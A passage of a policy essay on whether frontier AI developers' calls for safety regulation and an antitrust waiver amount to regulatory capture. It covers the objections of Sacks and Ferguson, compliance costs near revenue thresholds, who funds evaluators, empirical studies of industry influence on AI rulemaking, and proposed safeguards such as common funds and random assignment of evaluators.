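The comparison is partly fair, because the Swiss company that collected the cartonboard makers' figures did a job similar to the evaluators'. But evaluators help a cartel only if they pass on information that is useful to a developer's rivals, such as the news that it will have a stronger model ready in March. A report that a developer skipped a safety test benefits the public.

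### Slowing down without permission

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone. In his post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, he argues that their two companies hold a duopoly at the frontier and so can set its pace themselves. He thinks they have good selfish reasons to slow down, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

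Sacks is right that a company needs no waiver to be careful. Anthropic, for example, has already delayed a model. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it". Competitors might need the waiver he objects to before they could make such an agreement.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large accidents, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. Amodei fears damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A possible $300 billion lawsuit would deter a developer worth $20 billion no more than a possible $20 billion one.

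Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the developers want an exemption because they don't want to slow down alone while rivals advance at full speed, Clubic reports. Their behaviour is consistent with this. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself but proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay. But a company that would rather talk about restraint than practise it would have behaved in much the same way.

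### The charge of moat-digging

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in September. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The Indian Express reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said that companies asking for both wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

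Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that rules aimed only at large developers with large legal teams let those developers write the rules. This objection applies even without a waiver. He also thought Amodei had given no attention to controlling the officials who would have the power to block a model.

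Amodei replied in August that whether regulation concentrates power depends on the content of the rules. He pointed out that California's law on frontier models exempts companies below $500 million and that Anthropic had objected when an earlier bill set a lower figure. He also compared good institutions to courts, which can feel elitist but protect weak people better than a mob does.

In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) defends regulation with the example of San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite facing more rules than AI companies do. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier AI company, so the example is weak evidence about an industry that only a few firms can afford to enter.

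Townhall's preferred example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline. Amodei also draws on aviation, but he means the technical testing of aircraft. Regulators certify any aircraft that passes, whereas the board decided whether the market needed another airline. An AI regulator would be much less useful to incumbents if it had to approve every model that met a published standard.

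A safety test can still become a barrier in at least two ways. One is through the order of testing. Sacks warned of long queues for approval, and if an agency can test only ten models a year and companies submit fifteen, whoever decides the order can favour a particular developer without changing the standard. Another is through the standard itself. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps to set a safety threshold gains influence over when, or whether, a competitor's model clears it.

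Developers' positions on details can help to reveal their motives, just as the oil tariff of 1932 cast doubt on the conservation case for quotas. A company worried mainly about accidents should accept evaluators it didn't choose, liability for harm and a stricter rule for itself than for the companies behind it. Amodei has publicly supported the last two, but the leaked draft of Anthropic's bill would have overridden much state law, so the evidence is mixed.

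### A $20 million bill

Critics often say that large companies can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones. Suppose, for example, that tests, reports and outside evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 4 percent for one with revenue of $500 million.

A threshold removes the burden from the smallest companies but can leave a company just above it with less profit than one just below. Suppose the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. At $500 million in revenue, it earns $100 million. If its revenue grows to $550 million, it earns $110 million, pays $20 million for compliance and is left with $90 million. Its revenue has to reach $600 million before its profit returns to $100 million. A company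 near the threshold may therefore put off growing, or sell itself to a larger developer that already pays for compliance.

| Revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold | Cost with a $5 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | None | None |
| $550 million | 3.6% | 3.6% | None |
| $6 billion | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

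Raising the threshold to $5 billion would make the jump much less burdensome. A company would only have to grow from $5 billion to $5.1 billion to recover the cost. But a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. Anthropic's June framework addresses this with an alternative test of $1 billion a year in research spending, and $20 million would be at most 2 percent of such a budget.

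Another solution is to charge developers in proportion to their revenue and use the money to pay for everyone's tests. At 0.04 percent, the company with $500 million in revenue would pay $200,000. The large developers would object, but a company that wants its proposals to favour challengers would find it hard to justify its objection.

The waiting period could cost developers more than the paperwork does. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research spends about $164 million in 60 days. If the wait left a fifth of that work idle, the developer would lose about $33 million each time. A large developer could move its staff and chips to other projects, but a start-up with only one model might not be able to.

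### What the law may already allow

The need for a waiver is disputed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the antitrust laws don't forbid legitimate cooperation on safety, so it needs no exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

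They had a precedent in a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The statement covered information such as attack signatures and ways to defend against attacks, as distinct from prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic, he thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that a legitimate deal or joint project reasonably needs, such as a promise by someone selling a bakery not to open another shop next door.

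Lawrence's argument would probably cover developers that build a test together and agree not to release a model until it passes. The argument is much weaker if the developers agree only to slow down, because the slowdown would then serve no larger project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that delayed releases as a side effect.

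In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause. This doesn't contradict the officials, because most of them were talking about sharing safety information. As Mondaq notes, talks about release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation come much closer to the kind of agreement antitrust law forbids. Official guidance also can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

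AI developers that agree on a common safety standard could treat it as a maximum. Car makers cooperated on technology to clean exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An exemption for "safety" talks would need to let members share better safeguards without letting them agree not to use them.

### Who pays the evaluators

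Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Hot Air goes further and claims that Anthropic and people around it directly control the whole network of safety institutions.

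All of these claims come from opinion writers hostile to the proposals. A grant and a marriage are possible conflicts of interest, but they don't amount to control, and The American Conservative doesn't identify any finding that METR softened. METR has also published an unflattering account of an accident at OpenAI and a figure showing how quickly Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's work. Still, an evaluator with legal power over Anthropic's competitors would have to meet a higher standard than a volunteer.

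The American Conservative makes a more serious claim about money, that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If the figure is right, one unfavourable report could put $200 million a year of Accenture's income at risk. The nearest historical case is Oklahoma's umpire, whose salary came from the oil producers he supervised.

Anthropic's own June framework would restrict such arrangements. Anthropic (2026) says an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest. It suggests that evaluators disclose funding, jobs and shareholdings, wait before moving to a developer, and be paid from a common fund. It isn't clear that a five-year contract with one developer would meet these standards.

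The framework also covers "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient reviewer. Suppose four of five licensed evaluators would each pass a flawed model 10 percent of the time, and the fifth would pass it 80 percent of the time. A developer that can choose the fifth evaluator has an 80 percent chance of getting the model passed. If an agency assigns the evaluator at random, the chance falls to 24 percent. Random assignment costs little and doesn't require proof that the fifth evaluator is biased.

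### What research has found about industry influence

In 2024 Kevin Wei and co-authors published interviews with 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. The study collected informed opinions rather than measuring influence directly, and it predates the requests for a binding speed limit. But its findings suggest that companies may gain more by loosening a rule than by imposing one on rivals.

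Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one possible route to capture. American agencies usually have to invite written comments on a proposed rule, and a company could swamp officials with technical material that nobody else has the means to check. The researchers gathered comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and had 2,664 after removing very short submissions and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared groups while adjusting for comment length.

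Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of businesses' comments included self-citations, a share that didn't differ reliably from other groups'. More than half of all self-citations came from just 38 of the 779 commenting organisations, including universities and civil society groups.

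Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. They say "alone" because companies can also influence policy through lobbying, testimony and the press. The study counts sources but doesn't trace whether officials acted on them, so a company could have cited very little and still got the rule it wanted. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave some of this work to the associations that represent them.

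Other work points to less visible routes for capture. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose, so an official reading it would not have known to discount it.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry participation did much to shape Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which leaves developers considerable discretion over how they comply. Meta still refused to sign it. A company that helps write a rule may not get what it wants, and companies often want different things.

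Two legal papers explain why AI might be especially prone to capture, though neither measures whether it has happened. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites rapid change, concentrated resources and companies' greater knowledge than their regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case against a central regulator, but adds that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new barriers. Leaving AI to existing law therefore wouldn't remove the risk of capture.

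### Safeguards

**Drafting in public.** The National Recovery Administration held public hearings, but it received applications faster than it could read them. An AI agency would need enough technical staff to test a developer's claims and write its own draft. The findings on public comments are encouraging, since universities and civil society groups supply a lot of evidence when asked. But they can't comment on test results they never see, so the agency should publish the data behind each threshold unless it would help an attacker.

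**Independent evaluators.** If developers paid a levy into a common fund, an evaluator's next contract would no longer depend on a favorable report. Together with random assignment, this is probably the most valuable safeguard. Access matters just as much. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic admitted six METR researchers in October, and they can presumably follow only a fraction of the company's work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic also wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own use. Evaluators who saw only the legal version could miss what the company actually does.

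**Expiry dates.** Europe's first steel quotas were due to last eight months, but the system ran for almost eight years. An expiry date is therefore not enough unless renewal requires fresh evidence. An antitrust waiver should lapse quickly, because it removes a protection that buyers normally have. A duty to test dangerous models is less suited to an expiry date, because the danger may be growing when the law expires, and developers that disliked the duty would only have to block renewal to end it.

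An agency that blocks a model should publish which threshold the model crossed and what the developer would have to fix. Other developers could then check whether officials had treated a rival more gently. Anthropic's framework would require equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and let developers challenge a decision quickly in court. One version would also let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an incomplete test or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. That would restrain political favouritism but make the choice of evaluator even more important.

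**No exchange of commercial plans.** Developers could share attack methods, failed safeguards and accident reports under rules like those of 2014, with a government lawyer present and a record that others can inspect. Commercial plans are harder to keep out of talks about speed, because two developers can't agree on how fast to improve their models without revealing something about when the next ones will be ready. If an agency sets the waiting period, each developer can give its schedule to the agency without seeing its rival's.
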